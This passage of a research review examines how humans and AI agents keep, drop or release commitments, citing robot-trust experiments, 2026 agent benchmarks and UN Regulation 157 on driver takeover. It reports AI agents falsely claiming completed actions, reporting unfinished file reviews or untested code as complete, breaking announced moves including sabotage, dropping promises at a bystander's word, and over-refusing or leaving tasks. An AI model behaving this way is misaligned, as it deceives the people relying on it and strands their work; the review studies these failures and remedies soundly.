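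The difference is statistically reliable but small, less than a fifth of the typical variation in people's answers. Coordination slightly changed what viewers expected Thomas to do, but not whether they thought he had an obligation to help. Only 13 per cent thought he had one when the men worked in a chain, and 12 per cent when they worked separately.

These viewers were judging strangers, so their answers don't show how committed the partners would feel. Other studies look at the partners. *The fruits of our labour* cites evidence that coordinating with someone makes people persist longer at a boring or effortful task for that person's benefit. *Turning on the we-mode*, a systematic review, describes two studies in which people felt more committed to partners who adapted to them than to partners who didn't.

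An AI agent adapts to its user almost continuously. If the effect of close coordination carries over to agents, an administrator who approves each conversion rule just before the agent applies it will feel that they are both committed to finishing, much more than if she had given it a list of rules and left. This feeling can keep two people working on a shared task, but with an agent it may affect only the administrator. Close coordination would then make her more confident that the agent will continue without making it more likely to do so.

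Chennells and Michael report that people also worked harder and persisted longer at dull tasks when their partner seemed to be making an effort. The researchers use such findings to explain how people decide whether to break a commitment. In their example, James has agreed to walk in the park with Giulia on Saturday morning, but then either a water pipe springs a leak or someone he met the night before is making him breakfast. He could ring Giulia and ask her to release him, but asking may be awkward for him and refusing may be awkward for her. Even if she agrees, he may feel that he has let her down.

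Chennells and Michael propose that James decides by imagining a negotiation with Giulia, including how she would feel if she had already driven an hour to the park. They call this *virtual bargaining*, but offer no experiment to test the theory. It suggests that machines might differ from human partners, because a person thinking of abandoning an AI agent halfway through a job may have no one's disappointment to imagine.

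### A robot that is busy

In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a robot declines to help. Thirty-eight people played a computer game for about 20 minutes, searching a burning building alongside a robot. They could put out half of the fires themselves and had to call the robot for the rest. Halfway through, the robot didn't come. It was out of the player's sight, helping a bystander leave the building, and became available again after 30 seconds.

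Nineteen of the players received the message "I'm busy" from the robot. The other 19 received a message that it couldn't come right now because "I need to go help someone evacuate the building first." The game was identical for both groups from then on. Players rated their trust in the robot nine times during the game, on a scale from 1 to 10, and filled in a longer trust questionnaire before and after playing.

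| Message | Rating before the refusal | Rating just after it | Rating at the end | Questionnaire before the game | Questionnaire after the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 | 70.59 | 64.24 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 | 72.20 | 66.41 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial loss of trust. But as players went on fighting fires with the robot, those who had received an explanation regained almost all of the trust they had lost, while the others regained about half, even though the robot did the same work for both groups. Webb and colleagues suggest that people first react emotionally to being turned down and only later consider whether the robot had a good reason.

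If so, an explanation is most useful when the partners will keep working together. The robot was gone for half a minute, and its partner then had several fires in which to see whether it was reliable. An agent that stops for good at two on Sunday morning gives the administrator no such chance, and its explanation may do little for her trust until she next uses it, perhaps weeks later. She would still want an explanation, since it could tell her what to fix.

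The evidence is weaker than it looks from the ratings. With 19 people in each group, a few unusual players could have shifted the averages considerably. The final difference in ratings, 7.89 against 6.21, is the firmest result, because it compares two separate groups with a test designed for that. But Webb and colleagues also used this test to compare each group's ratings before and after the refusal, as if different people had given the two sets of answers. This usually makes a real change harder to detect when people who start out trusting also tend to end up trusting.

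Webb and colleagues found a statistically significant fall in trust scores on the questionnaire in the "I'm busy" group but not in the explanation group, which they interpret as a sign that the explanation helped. However, the falls were almost the same size, at 6.35 points (p = 0.047) and 5.79 points (p = 0.09), and the first was only just within the conventional limit for significance. A test suited to repeated answers from the same people might well have found that trust fell in both groups. The questionnaire results therefore provide hardly any evidence that the explanation protected trust. Scores on two extra questions, about whether the robot had integrity and acted as part of the team, did rise in the explanation group and fall in the other.

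The explanation was longer and more polite than the other message, gave a moral reason, and used the word "first", which implied that the robot would come once it had finished. Any of these differences could have produced the recovery. The hint that the robot will return is the most useful part for someone planning around a partner, and testing a message such as "Busy, back in 30 seconds" would show whether that hint is enough by itself. The experiment also had no group whose robot always came, so it can't show how much of the fall on the questionnaire was due to the refusal.

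Players could not act on their distrust of the robot because some fires required it. A player who rated it 4 out of 10 had to call it as often as one who rated it 8.

### Robots that did not come when called

Several of the same researchers had earlier run a similar experiment with physical robots. Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024), in *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, recruited 20 members of the public, a police officer and a firefighter in a former department store in Bristol. Each participant searched a large room for pretend gas leaks with two small wheeled robots, which two experimenters secretly drove. Participants used a tablet to scan codes on the imaginary pipes. Five codes marked safe valves, which they could check alone for one point each. The other five marked damaged pipes, worth five points each, where they had to call a robot and wait while it scanned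 too.

For half of the participants, the robots did not answer calls between the third and sixth minutes, though they continued their rounds in plain view. The tablet displayed "Possible communications problem", and anyone who called a robot during that time saw the message "Robot is unavailable".

Participants who experienced the outage trusted the robots less at the end than those who did not. They sent the robots about 35 messages on average, compared with about 12, and took 8 minutes 28 seconds to finish instead of 6 minutes 15 seconds. Some stood still and kept pressing the button. Others continued with the codes they could scan alone and came back to the shared ones later, which was probably the best use of the time.

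The most common first response was to call the other robot, which didn't help because both robots had become unavailable at once. The same can happen with two AI models from one supplier.

Although trust fell, the participants completed about as many shared scans as the group without an outage, averaging 4.4 against 4.9. That difference is too small to count as evidence of an effect in a group of this size. Milivojevic and colleagues think the participants were committed enough to the search to return to the shared codes once the robots responded again. The participants also had little choice if they wanted the five points. One of them doubted whether "trust" was the right word for a robot but added, "I do rely on things".

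In interviews afterwards, people gave very different accounts of the same three minutes. One said, "I thought they were doing something selfish", and felt that a human's request should take priority. Others thought the robots were busy with something more important. Some called the robots rude because of the message that they were unavailable. The tablet had mentioned a possible communications problem, but this evidently wasn't enough of an explanation for people who could see the robots driving about.

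One participant first suspected a signal problem, or a robot that couldn't handle two requests at once, but began to wonder about the robot's integrity after three or four unanswered calls. The three-year-olds in the elephant game also distinguished a breakdown from a defection, but they did so after a single interruption. Repeated failures may push people towards the less charitable explanation, though one interview is only weak evidence for this.

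When the robots began to respond again, some participants regained part of their trust. One went back to "half trust", because the robot might cut out again for a long time. This was reasonable, since the tablet had announced that communications were restored but gave no reason to think they would stay that way.

### Explanations, apologies, promises and denials

Talking does less to repair trust if a partner stops more than once. Webb and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, who tested apologies, denials, promises and explanations from a robot that kept failing. None fully repaired people's trust in the robot's integrity or returned trust to its original level. Webb and colleagues add that the failures may have come too close together for trust to recover in between.

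Promises are the riskiest of these remedies. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) reviews two studies that tested them. In Karli and colleagues' study, a robot that promised to do better gained more trust than one that only explained its failure. In Nesset and colleagues' study, a robot promised to improve and then failed again, and trust fell further than if it had not responded to the first failure. These results are compatible if a promise raises expectations and the later failure disappoints them. An agent that will stop again the next time it encounters a medical record would do better to say so than to promise that it won't.

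Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, studied what people do after such messages as well as what they say. Sixteen people each worked through 60 simulated medicine deliveries in a hospital, choosing each time whether to send a robot on its own or steer it themselves. The robot had a 75 per cent chance of completing a delivery on its own. After a failure, it gave one of four messages: a short explanation, a long explanation that included what the staff were doing about the problem, an apology with a promise, or a denial that it had made a mistake.

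The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which a person is always in a state of either high or low trust. Nobody can observe the state directly, but the model infers it from whether the person sends the robot out alone. It gives these estimates of what happens after a failed delivery:

| Robot's message | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
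| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Denial | 88% | 0% |

Denial preserved trust best, and the long explanation restored it best. A successful delivery did more than either message for a distrustful person, restoring high trust 21 per cent of the time. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against false denials. The study had only sixteen participants and four messages, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. Each delivery also involved a robot with a new name, so participants never saw whether a robot that promised to do better did so.

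A more basic problem is that participants often sent the robot out alone even though the scoring favored steering it. They earned 50 points when the robot succeeded alone, lost 100 when it failed, and earned 30 for steering it themselves. Their reliance threshold was therefore (30 + 100)/(50 + 100), or about 0.87, well above the robot's success rate of 0.75. Sending it out alone earned 12.5 points on average, compared with 30 for steering. Yet people in the high-trust state sent it out alone on at least nine deliveries in ten, and those in the low-trust state did so about half the time.

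Some participants may have found steering tedious enough to give up 17.5 points each time to avoid it. For anyone who didn't, every message that restored their trust encouraged the worse choice. An explanation that restores trust helps only if the partner is worth relying on, and measuring trust alone can't show whether it is.

What a robot should say after a failure may also depend on the state in which the failure leaves the task. In an experiment by Tabatabaei and colleagues, 54 people each solved six shape puzzles with a one-armed robot, taking turns to place the pieces. The robot failed in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It put a piece in the wrong place, failed to grip a piece and carried on as if holding it, or froze for 15 seconds with a piece in its gripper. Afterwards it said nothing, apologised in case something had gone wrong, or named the fault and apologised. When it named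 a misplaced or dropped piece, it also corrected the mistake.

People clearly trusted the robot more when it acknowledged misplacing or dropping a piece, and the vague apology worked about as well as the specific one. After a freeze, the closest of the three failures to a withdrawal, neither apology had a detectable effect. A likely reason is that the freeze ended by itself and left nothing to repair, while a misplaced piece spoiled the puzzle until someone moved it, so the person could learn from the robot's admission that there might be something to fix. There were only about 18 freezes with each kind of response, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

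A migration that stops halfway is more like the misplaced piece than the freeze, because it leaves work behind. So it's worth telling the administrator that the agent has stopped, even if the agent can't say exactly why.

### Getting used to a partner's failures

Tabatabaei and colleagues also tested whether people cope better with familiar kinds of failure. Eighteen participants saw the same failure three times, and 36 saw each of the three failures once. After the second failure, people who had seen two different kinds rated the robot as less intelligent than those who had seen the same kind twice. By the third failure, this difference had disappeared. In the paper's summary, the researchers report that repeating the same failure did less damage to both trust and perceived intelligence, but their tests showed no significant difference in trust at any stage.

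Three failures in half an hour gave participants few chances to learn. In the group that always saw a freeze, the robot froze in every second puzzle, each time while placing its second piece. A participant who noticed this pattern could have predicted the last freeze exactly, and might have used the 15 seconds to plan her next move. Participants rated only how reliable, competent and intelligent the robot seemed, so the questionnaires would not have shown whether anyone did this.

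Longer acquaintance seems to help more. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study in which professional dancers gradually came to trust a robot that had at first seemed unpredictable, as they got better at anticipating its patterns. In another, logistics workers came to trust an imperfect AI planning system more as they learned to anticipate its suggestions and adjust them. In both cases the users got better at predicting the system, which fits the earlier calculation of the value of knowing where a partner will fail.

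### Comparing people and machines as partners

These experiments differ in too many ways to show whether people react differently to human and machine partners. The children protested at once when a playmate defected, while at least one adult in Bristol first offered a technical explanation and became suspicious only after several failures. People may give machines the benefit of the doubt, but the difference could equally reflect the participants' ages, the warning on the tablet, or the fact that the robots came back after three minutes and the puppet never did. The children's partner was also not simply human, since it was a puppet that an adult moved and voiced.

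The robot experiments described here show that an explanation can help a robot regain trust, but none included a human partner for comparison, so they do not show whether an explanation would help a human colleague more or less. Kachel and colleagues show that asking for release reduces blame, but they tested this only with puppets as partners. An adult might find the same request from a software agent considerate, or absurd if she knows the agent will stop whatever she answers. The idea that close coordination commits a person to an AI agent without committing the agent is also an inference from studies of people working with people.

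In nine experiments published in 2021, Jurgis Karpus and colleagues had people play economic games with either another person or an AI. The players expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person, but they cooperated with it less and exploited it more. This fits the suggestion that people find it easier to let down a partner whose disappointment they can't picture, although the games were not long tasks that one side could abandon partway through.

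Withdrawal would not be hard to test directly. Researchers could rerun Webb and colleagues' firefighting game and tell half of the players that a person in another room was controlling the robot, leaving the refusal, the message and the 30-second wait unchanged.

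## Tests of whether AI agents keep, drop or release their promises

The children who collected beads with a puppet could see it walk out, but when an AI agent fails to check the record counts on Monday as it promised, the administrator may learn of it only when a customer complains about a missing invoice. In 2026 several research groups measured how often agents let people down in this way, and some of them tested remedies.

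### Promises that nothing can carry out

Tang and colleagues measured how often models make empty commitments. They assembled 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." Others asked for an alert when something happened, for a call from a staff member or a delivery the next day, or for the agent to remember a fact for next time. Four small open models (8 to 14 billion parameters) answered every request in five set-ups. The models received descriptions of their tools but no information about whether they would run again.

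| What the agent has | What this lets it do later | Replies that failed |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | Nothing | 45.9% |
| Basic tools (clock, calculator, document search) | Nothing | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | Run again at a set time, send reminders | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory | Recall facts in later conversations | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and a ticket system | Ask a human team to act | 23.7% |

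A reply failed if it contained an empty commitment, claimed an action that never happened, or promised something without calling a tool that could have arranged it. When no tools were available, 37.2 per cent of replies contained an empty commitment and another 8.7 per cent made a false claim such as "Done! Reminder set." Most of the remaining replies honestly declined.

In that set-up, 54.8 per cent of the promises failed because the agent would not be running at the promised time, and 43.9 per cent because it lacked the means, such as an email tool or a memory. The other 1.3 per cent were promises on behalf of other people, but this share rose to 27.3 per cent when the models played a customer support agent. With a scheduler, the models almost never promised to act when they would not be running, but 32.1 per cent of their promises were still impossible to keep because they had no email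 tool or memory. A scheduler would therefore let the administrator count on the agent to run a check on Monday morning, but not to remember next month which tables she had exempted.

GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger commercial model, failed in only 4.4 per cent of its replies without tools and declined honestly in 81.6 per cent. It made no false claim of a completed action in any of its 5,860 replies across all the set-ups. When it had a scheduler, it backed the request with a call to the scheduler in 34.8 per cent of replies, and in roughly as many it mostly asked a question first. These figures call for some caution because GPT-6.1 Sol was also the study's judge and graded its own replies.

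The rate of 45.9 per cent depends on an automatic checker. One part extracts promises from a reply without access to the set-up, fixed rules decide whether the available tools could fulfil them, and the judge model decides the rest. Tang and colleagues compared the checker with 400 human labels. It flagged 92 per cent of the failures that the annotators found, but the annotators agreed with only 69 per cent of the failures it flagged. The disputed cases were typically honest refusals or clarifying questions that the checker had mistaken for empty promises. If all of them are false alarms and the checker missed no failures, the rate is 31.5 per cent.

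The failure rate depends at least as much on which requests are tested. Without tools, the models failed on 82 per cent of requests to remember something but only about 19 per cent of requests to watch for an event. They failed on 51.7 per cent of requests the researchers wrote from templates, 26.2 per cent of those taken from commands to voice assistants, and 12 per cent of those taken from customer support. In logs of real conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, Tang and colleagues estimate about 0.4 empty commitments per thousand replies, because people at that time rarely asked a chatbot to do anything later. People who share a weekend's work with an agent often make such requests.

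### Three fixes and what they cost

The fix that takes the least computation is to tell the model the facts about its runtime, for example that it runs only when the user sends a message. A second fix, the *capability card*, also instructs the model to call the right tool immediately or say that the task is impossible. The third takes the most computation because it runs the checker on every reply and has the model rewrite those that fail. All three can make a model refuse requests it could have fulfilled, which Tang and colleagues call over-refusal.

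| Fix | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Change in over-refusal with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | – |
| State the facts | 25.0% | 14.7% | +1.9 points |
| Capability card | 5.3% | 10.4% | +8.8 points |
| Check and rewrite | 3.4% | 2.3% | +0.8 points |

Stating the facts helps when a model cannot act later, because the model then says that it cannot. But it does not make a model use a scheduler it already has.

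Whether the capability card is worthwhile depends on how bad an empty promise is compared with a needless refusal. If the stakes resemble those of the migration, replacing an empty promise with an honest refusal moves the administrator from −6 to 4, a gain of 10. Replacing a kept promise with a needless refusal moves her from 10 to 4, a loss of 6. The scheduler could serve about two thirds of the requests, so for every hundred requests the card prevents about four failures and causes about six needless refusals, and the gains and losses nearly cancel out. Checking and rewriting is clearly better here because it prevents twelve or thirteen failures and causes less than one needless refusal, though every reply needs an extra pass through the checker.

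The figures for rewriting somewhat overstate how well it works, because the same checker chose which replies to rewrite and then graded the results. Any failure it missed stayed in the reply and didn't count against rewriting. Rewriting also never adds the missing call to the scheduler. The user learns that no reminder exists early enough to use her fallback, but she still has to set the reminder herself.

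Llama 3.1 8B failed in half of its replies without tools, but with a scheduler it backed 77 per cent of its replies with a call and almost never refused needlessly. Qwen3.5 9B made the fewest bad promises without tools, but refused 15 per cent of the requests that its scheduler could have handled. A company that chose its model by testing it without tools might therefore pick one that refuses requests it could handle with the tools it later receives.

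### Who can call off a promise

Even if the agent can keep its promise, someone may tell it not to. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, built 1,440 scripted episodes of workplace chat to test how agents respond. In a typical episode, Alice asks the assistant to book a meeting room once an agenda is final, and the assistant says it will. Someone may later cancel the request. This could be Alice, a colleague she has put in charge of the decision, another colleague, her manager or a bot. Whether or not anyone cancels, a program eventually announces that the agenda is final.

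As in Singh's account, release is up to the creditor, here Alice, or someone authorised by her or by company policy. In half of the episodes, the agent's instructions include a written policy to this effect. Under that policy, a manager has no such power by default, and the agent should check any other cancellation with the person who made the request.

An agent can drop a promise because someone who isn't entitled to cancel it says to, or carry it out after a valid release. It can also fail to act when nobody has cancelled the promise. The table gives the rates for six models in the 1,080 episodes used for the results, without the policy and then with it.

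| Model | Dropped a promise nobody had cancelled | Acted after a valid release | Dropped it, without asking, on the word of someone not entitled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% / 6% | 67% / 62% | 18% / 13% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8% / 6% | 53% / 43% | 19% / 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% / 67% | 32% / 25% | 61% / 56% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36% / 28% | 21% / 49% | 58% / 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% / 25% | 4% / 8% | 64% / 21% |
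| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% / 17% | 0% / 0% | 28% / 1% |

Dropping a promise that nobody has cancelled is the clearest case of withdrawal, and some models did it alarmingly often. GPT-6 Luna kept 64 per cent of these promises without the policy, barely above the administrator's reliance threshold of 0.625. The results are partly due to a flaw in the test. One of the six kinds of task was to post an announcement, but the request left out the text. Several models sensibly asked for it, received a reply that didn't contain it, and never posted anything. Excluding that task lowers the share of promises dropped without the policy from 17 per cent to zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, from 31 to 20 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B, and only from 64 to 57 per cent for Llama. Llama seems to forget most of its promises whatever anyone says to it, so its 61 per cent in the last column is not evidence that it gives in to colleagues.

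The two smallest models after Llama usually made the other mistake, keeping a promise after being released from it. When Alice cancelled, Qwen3.5-9B would reply "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday," and then book the room a few turns later when the agenda was final. This can do as much damage as withdrawal. An administrator who decides on Saturday not to move the payment table needs the agent to leave it in place on Sunday.

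The larger models kept track of cancellations but accepted them from almost anyone. Without the policy, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89 per cent of episodes in which an ordinary colleague told it to, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83 per cent. The figures were 97 and 100 per cent when the manager told them to. When a colleague only hinted that the room might not be needed, GPT-6.1 Sol asked Alice in 92 per cent of cases. In the migration, one message from a colleague in the shared channel, such as "don't bother with the payment table", could therefore stop the agent, and the administrator might not hear of it until Monday.

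When Alice had cancelled a promised task and a colleague who was not party to the promise then said to go ahead after all, five of the six models went ahead in at least two thirds of episodes without the policy. GPT-6.1 Sol, the sixth, did so in 8 per cent.

### What a policy and a ledger each repair

The written policy made the larger models ask before dropping a promise. Wei and colleagues also scored each run by a strict standard, which required the agent to do the right thing and, where a delegate had cancelled, to tell Alice. The policy raised the share of runs that met this standard from 50 to 81 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 35 to 63 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B. It did little for the small models that acted after a release. These models knew the rule and had accepted Alice's cancellation, but then lost track of the cancellation. GPT-6 Luna got worse, acting after a valid release in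 49 per cent of cases with the policy and 21 per cent without it.

Wei and colleagues therefore gave five of the models a *ledger*, a list of what the agent has promised, to whom, and whether each promise is open, released, done or on hold. The agent updates the list itself and sees it after every message. With the ledger and no policy, Qwen3.5-9B acted after a valid release in 6 per cent of cases, down from 67, and Gemma in 4 per cent, down from 53. Only Llama still did so often, in 24 per cent of cases.

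But an agent with a ledger follows what it has written there, and without a policy the entries were often wrong. When someone with no right to cancel a promise tried to cancel it, the models recorded a genuine release in 42 to 85 per cent of cases. As a result, Gemma dropped far more promises when bystanders tried to cancel them than it had without a ledger.

All five models did better with both the ledger and the policy than with the policy alone. GPT-6 Luna improved from 49 to 83 per cent by the strict standard. The other four gained 4 to 10 points, too little to be sure of in a test of this size.

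In a separate experiment, the researchers gave the models a note that accurately recorded whom each promise was owed to, but not whether it was still in force. Gemma then acted after a valid release even more often, in 74 per cent of cases, because the note still listed an open commitment to Alice after she had cancelled it. Adding a line about the release cut the rate to 32 per cent. Administrators who design such records for their agents should give every entry a status and the name of whoever last changed it.

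Letting a small model reason before it replied had much the same effect as using a larger model. In tests without the policy, Gemma acted after a valid release 9 per cent of the time when it reasoned first, down from 53 per cent, but it also became more likely to drop a promise when a bystander told it to. More capacity apparently helps a model remember what people said, but not recognise who has the authority to release it from a promise.

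### Announcements in one-shot games

Unlike these two experiments, the one Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* gave agents something to gain by breaking their word. They tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, in six classic games for three to five players. Each game is played once. All players announce a move publicly, then choose one privately. On average, the models chose a different move from the one they had announced in 56.6 per cent of scenarios.

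Shi and colleagues sort these deviations by their effect on the player and on the group, assuming that everyone else does as announced.

| Type | Player | Group | Example | How often models took the chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | No worse off | Cutting effort that was wasted because another player is doing less | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gains | Loses | Keeping tokens promised to a common pool | 38.4% |
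| Altruistic | Doesn't gain | Gains | Ordering the cheap dish after announcing the expensive one, when everyone splits the bill | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Doesn't gain | Doesn't gain | Backing out as the only volunteer, so that everyone suffers | 19.3% |

The last column covers only scenarios where that type of deviation was possible. Some of the sabotage may have been a gamble, because a volunteer who backs out gains if somebody else unexpectedly steps in.

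The headline figure is weaker evidence about promises than it seems. The researchers assigned the announcements, so that every model would face the same choices, and then told each model what it had supposedly announced. Three of the games offer two moves and three offer six, so a model that ignored its announcement would depart from it half the time in the first three games and five times out of six in the others, or 67 per cent overall. GPT-5-mini's rate was 66.7 per cent. The average for all nine models was lower, so the announcements had some influence on what the models did, but not much.

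Shi and colleagues argue that models which depart from assigned announcements would probably also depart from their own. That may be right, but a model that chose its own announcement could announce the move it intended to make. Every model also received the instruction "Your goal is to maximize your final payout." No human was relying on the announcement, and the players would never meet again. By contrast, an agent that tells the administrator it will finish the payment table has chosen its own words, is working for the person it addresses, and gains nothing by stopping. The games are better evidence about agents that bargain for rival owners, such as Sandholm and Lesser's contractors, whose payoffs would change if they had to pay a fee for leaving.

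An AI judge read the models' written reasoning for 20,428 broken announcements. For most models, the reasoning in the majority of cases contained little or no acknowledgement that the model was going back on what it had announced. This may also be true of agents at work, in which case the administrator can't count on finding a warning in an agent's reasoning before it drops a promise.

### Work reported as finished

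An agent can also stop early and say it has finished. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files, for example to decide whether a payments service was ready for release. Nobody obstructed the agents, and every collection was small enough for the model to take in at once. The researchers counted a file as read if even one distinctive line had reached the model.

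By this lenient test, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 per cent of those runs, the final report was misleading because it either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. The rate ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 per cent of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, while agents that had opened every file missed 32 per cent.

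Instructing an agent to divide the work among subagents (copies that each take a share) led to more complete reviews. It did not make agents' reports on incomplete reviews more honest, and it made the Claude models' reports less honest. In this experiment, a second agent on standby would have helped with the work but not with checking whether it had been done.

Smyth and colleagues warn that these rates don't apply to agents' work in general. They made the collections large and scattered the evidence across files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the five reviews outright. This is a nuisance for someone who needs the review, but she can still give the job to somebody else before any work has started.

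In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed 5,851 sessions of software developers' ordinary use of coding agents. Where an agent had stated a plan, it abandoned 27.7 per cent of the steps on average. Most of this is probably not troubling withdrawal, since agents revise their plans as they learn more about the code, and those that strayed further from their plans were no more likely to produce work that the developer later changed.

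The final reports are more of a problem. They covered only about one action in eleven, which is partly unavoidable because a typical session has 59 actions and a typical report contains four claims. But the more an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report matched the plan instead of the work it had done. In one session the agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them. An administrator who approved a plan on Friday and reads on Sunday that everything in it is complete should therefore check the log, especially if she knows that the agent had to depart from the plan.

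### Leaving when there is a way out

In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) tested how often models leave a conversation when given a way to end it. In some tests the model could leave by calling a tool or writing a set phrase, and in others the researchers asked it after each message whether it wanted to leave. Three open models continued real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and left between 0.28 and 32 per cent of them, depending on the model and the method.

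The upper figure is almost certainly too high. Models left more often when a different model had written the earlier replies in the conversation, which may have inflated the rates up to fourfold. Also, 22 per cent of the departures recorded by asking the model were false alarms. After correcting for both, Ensign and colleagues estimate that models would leave between 0.06 and 7 per cent of real conversations.

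The researchers then wrote 1,630 test messages based on the situations in which a model had left. The median rate of leaving was 1.7 per cent for OpenAI's models, 2.2 per cent for Anthropic's and 3.9 per cent for open models. Nearly nine in ten of the messages asked for something harmful, so these rates are a poor guide to how often models would leave office work. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. When the study appeared, few deployed systems let models leave, though Anthropic had recently given some Claude models that option.

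Some of the triggers, such as abuse, are familiar from human quarrels, but others would matter in a shared task. A Qwen model sometimes left after a user correctly pointed out a mistake, and its stated reason was that it could no longer trust itself to provide accurate information. An administrator who tests each batch and reports the errors would supply this trigger at the point in the migration when she most needs the agent to stay.

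Leaving is also different from refusing, so a user can't tell from how often a model refuses how often it would leave. In up to 13 per cent of the real conversations, depending on the model and method, a model left although it would have answered the request. Prompts designed to overcome refusals made the two Qwen models tested refuse less but leave more.

### What the administrator can find out, and when

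If the agent promises on Friday to check the counts on Monday, the administrator can see immediately whether it has a scheduler and has just used it. The agent's own assurance is poor evidence, at least from a small model, but a scheduler entry is good evidence if she reads it. Tang and colleagues checked only that a model had called a suitable tool, not that it had entered the right day.

She can't tell on Friday whether the agent will forget a promise or let a colleague cancel it, but she can test it first by having it promise something trivial and asking a colleague to call it off. If an agent gives in 89 per cent of the time, as Qwen3.8-27B did, at least one of two such trials would reveal this about 99 times in 100. Forgetting is harder to catch this way, because an agent that drops one promise in five would pass both trials 64 per cent of the time.

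False reports of finished work can be detected only afterwards, by comparing the report with the log. For some claims, a simple program can do this. Smyth and colleagues needed AI to interpret what an agent's report claimed, but not to establish which files the agent had opened. In the migration, using a script to count the rows in both databases would be more useful than asking the agent whether it has copied them all.

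Stronger models seem to make fewer empty promises and to keep better track of valid cancellations, and they follow a written release policy more closely. The gaps are large, but these comparisons between different models don't isolate the effect of greater ability. But Smyth and colleagues found that, within both the Claude and the GPT families, the more capable models were about as likely as the others to report an incomplete review as complete. OpenAI had earlier rewarded a model in training for admitting that it could not do a task, yet the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete runs.

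A larger model is more likely than a small one to remember a cancellation, but it may also be more likely to accept one from a bystander. A company should therefore write down who may cancel the agent's work before it switches to a larger model.

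## Evidence from automated driving, where the machine hands back control

Designers of automated cars expect the car to hand back control and have it warn the driver first, whereas an AI agent that reports a half-finished review as complete gives its user no sign that it has stopped. A car might drive itself along a motorway for half an hour, then return control because its exit is coming up or the weather has turned bad. For more than two decades, researchers have timed how long drivers take to resume control, mostly in simulators. Regulators have also specified how the car must warn the driver and what it must do if she doesn't respond.

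### The driver's job at Level 2 and Level 3

Engineers describe automated cars using a scale from SAE International, a standards body. At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to step in at once. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car also monitors the road, under limited conditions. The driver may read or watch a film, but she has to take over when the car signals her to. Researchers call this signal a *takeover request*.

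At Level 2, the driver must notice when the car can't handle the situation, even without a warning, whereas a Level 3 car must detect this and alert the driver, who must then respond. An administrator who checks each batch while her agent works is like a Level 2 driver. If she goes to bed and relies on the agent to wake her, she is treating it as a Level 3 system, whether or not its developer designed it as one.

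### A hand-back under Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving cars that keep themselves in lane without the driver's help. It covers speeds up to 130 km/h on roads that have a barrier between opposing traffic and are closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The regulation calls a hand-back of control to the driver a *transition demand*.

1. **Checking on the driver.** While the car drives, it monitors whether she could take over. She must be in her seat with her belt fastened, and at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, must each have shown within the last 30 seconds that she is available. If she is out of her seat for more than a second or unbuckles her belt, the car starts a transition demand. If only the signs of availability are missing, it warns her first, and starts the demand after 15 seconds at the latest unless she responds.
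2. **The demand.** The car shows a visual signal and adds a sound or a vibration. Any film or game on its built-in screens stops. The car keeps driving.
3. **Escalation.** Within four seconds, the warning must become stronger and include something she can feel.
4. **Taking over.** She can take control by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. Just taking hold of the wheel is enough only if the system also confirms that she is attentive, for example because she is looking at the road.
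5. **The minimum-risk manoeuvre.** If she does nothing, the car brings itself to a stop, starting no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began. It turns on its hazard lights, normally brakes no harder than 4 m/s², and stops in the safest place it can reach. It won't move off again without manual input, and the driver can't reactivate the system until she has restarted the engine.

The car may skip the wait and start the manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure, such as a loss of power.

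How early the demand must come depends on what causes it. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the exit even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s². It must therefore issue the demand at least 524 metres before the exit, or earlier if it brakes more gently. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or a load falling off a truck, the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem, which may leave much less room.

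For planned events, the notice is timed so that the car can still stop safely if the driver does not take over, which avoids having to predict how quickly she will respond. The regulation also allows a system to drive faster than 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. A slower system may stop in its own lane if that is the least risky option available to it, although a stationary car on a motorway is still a hazard.

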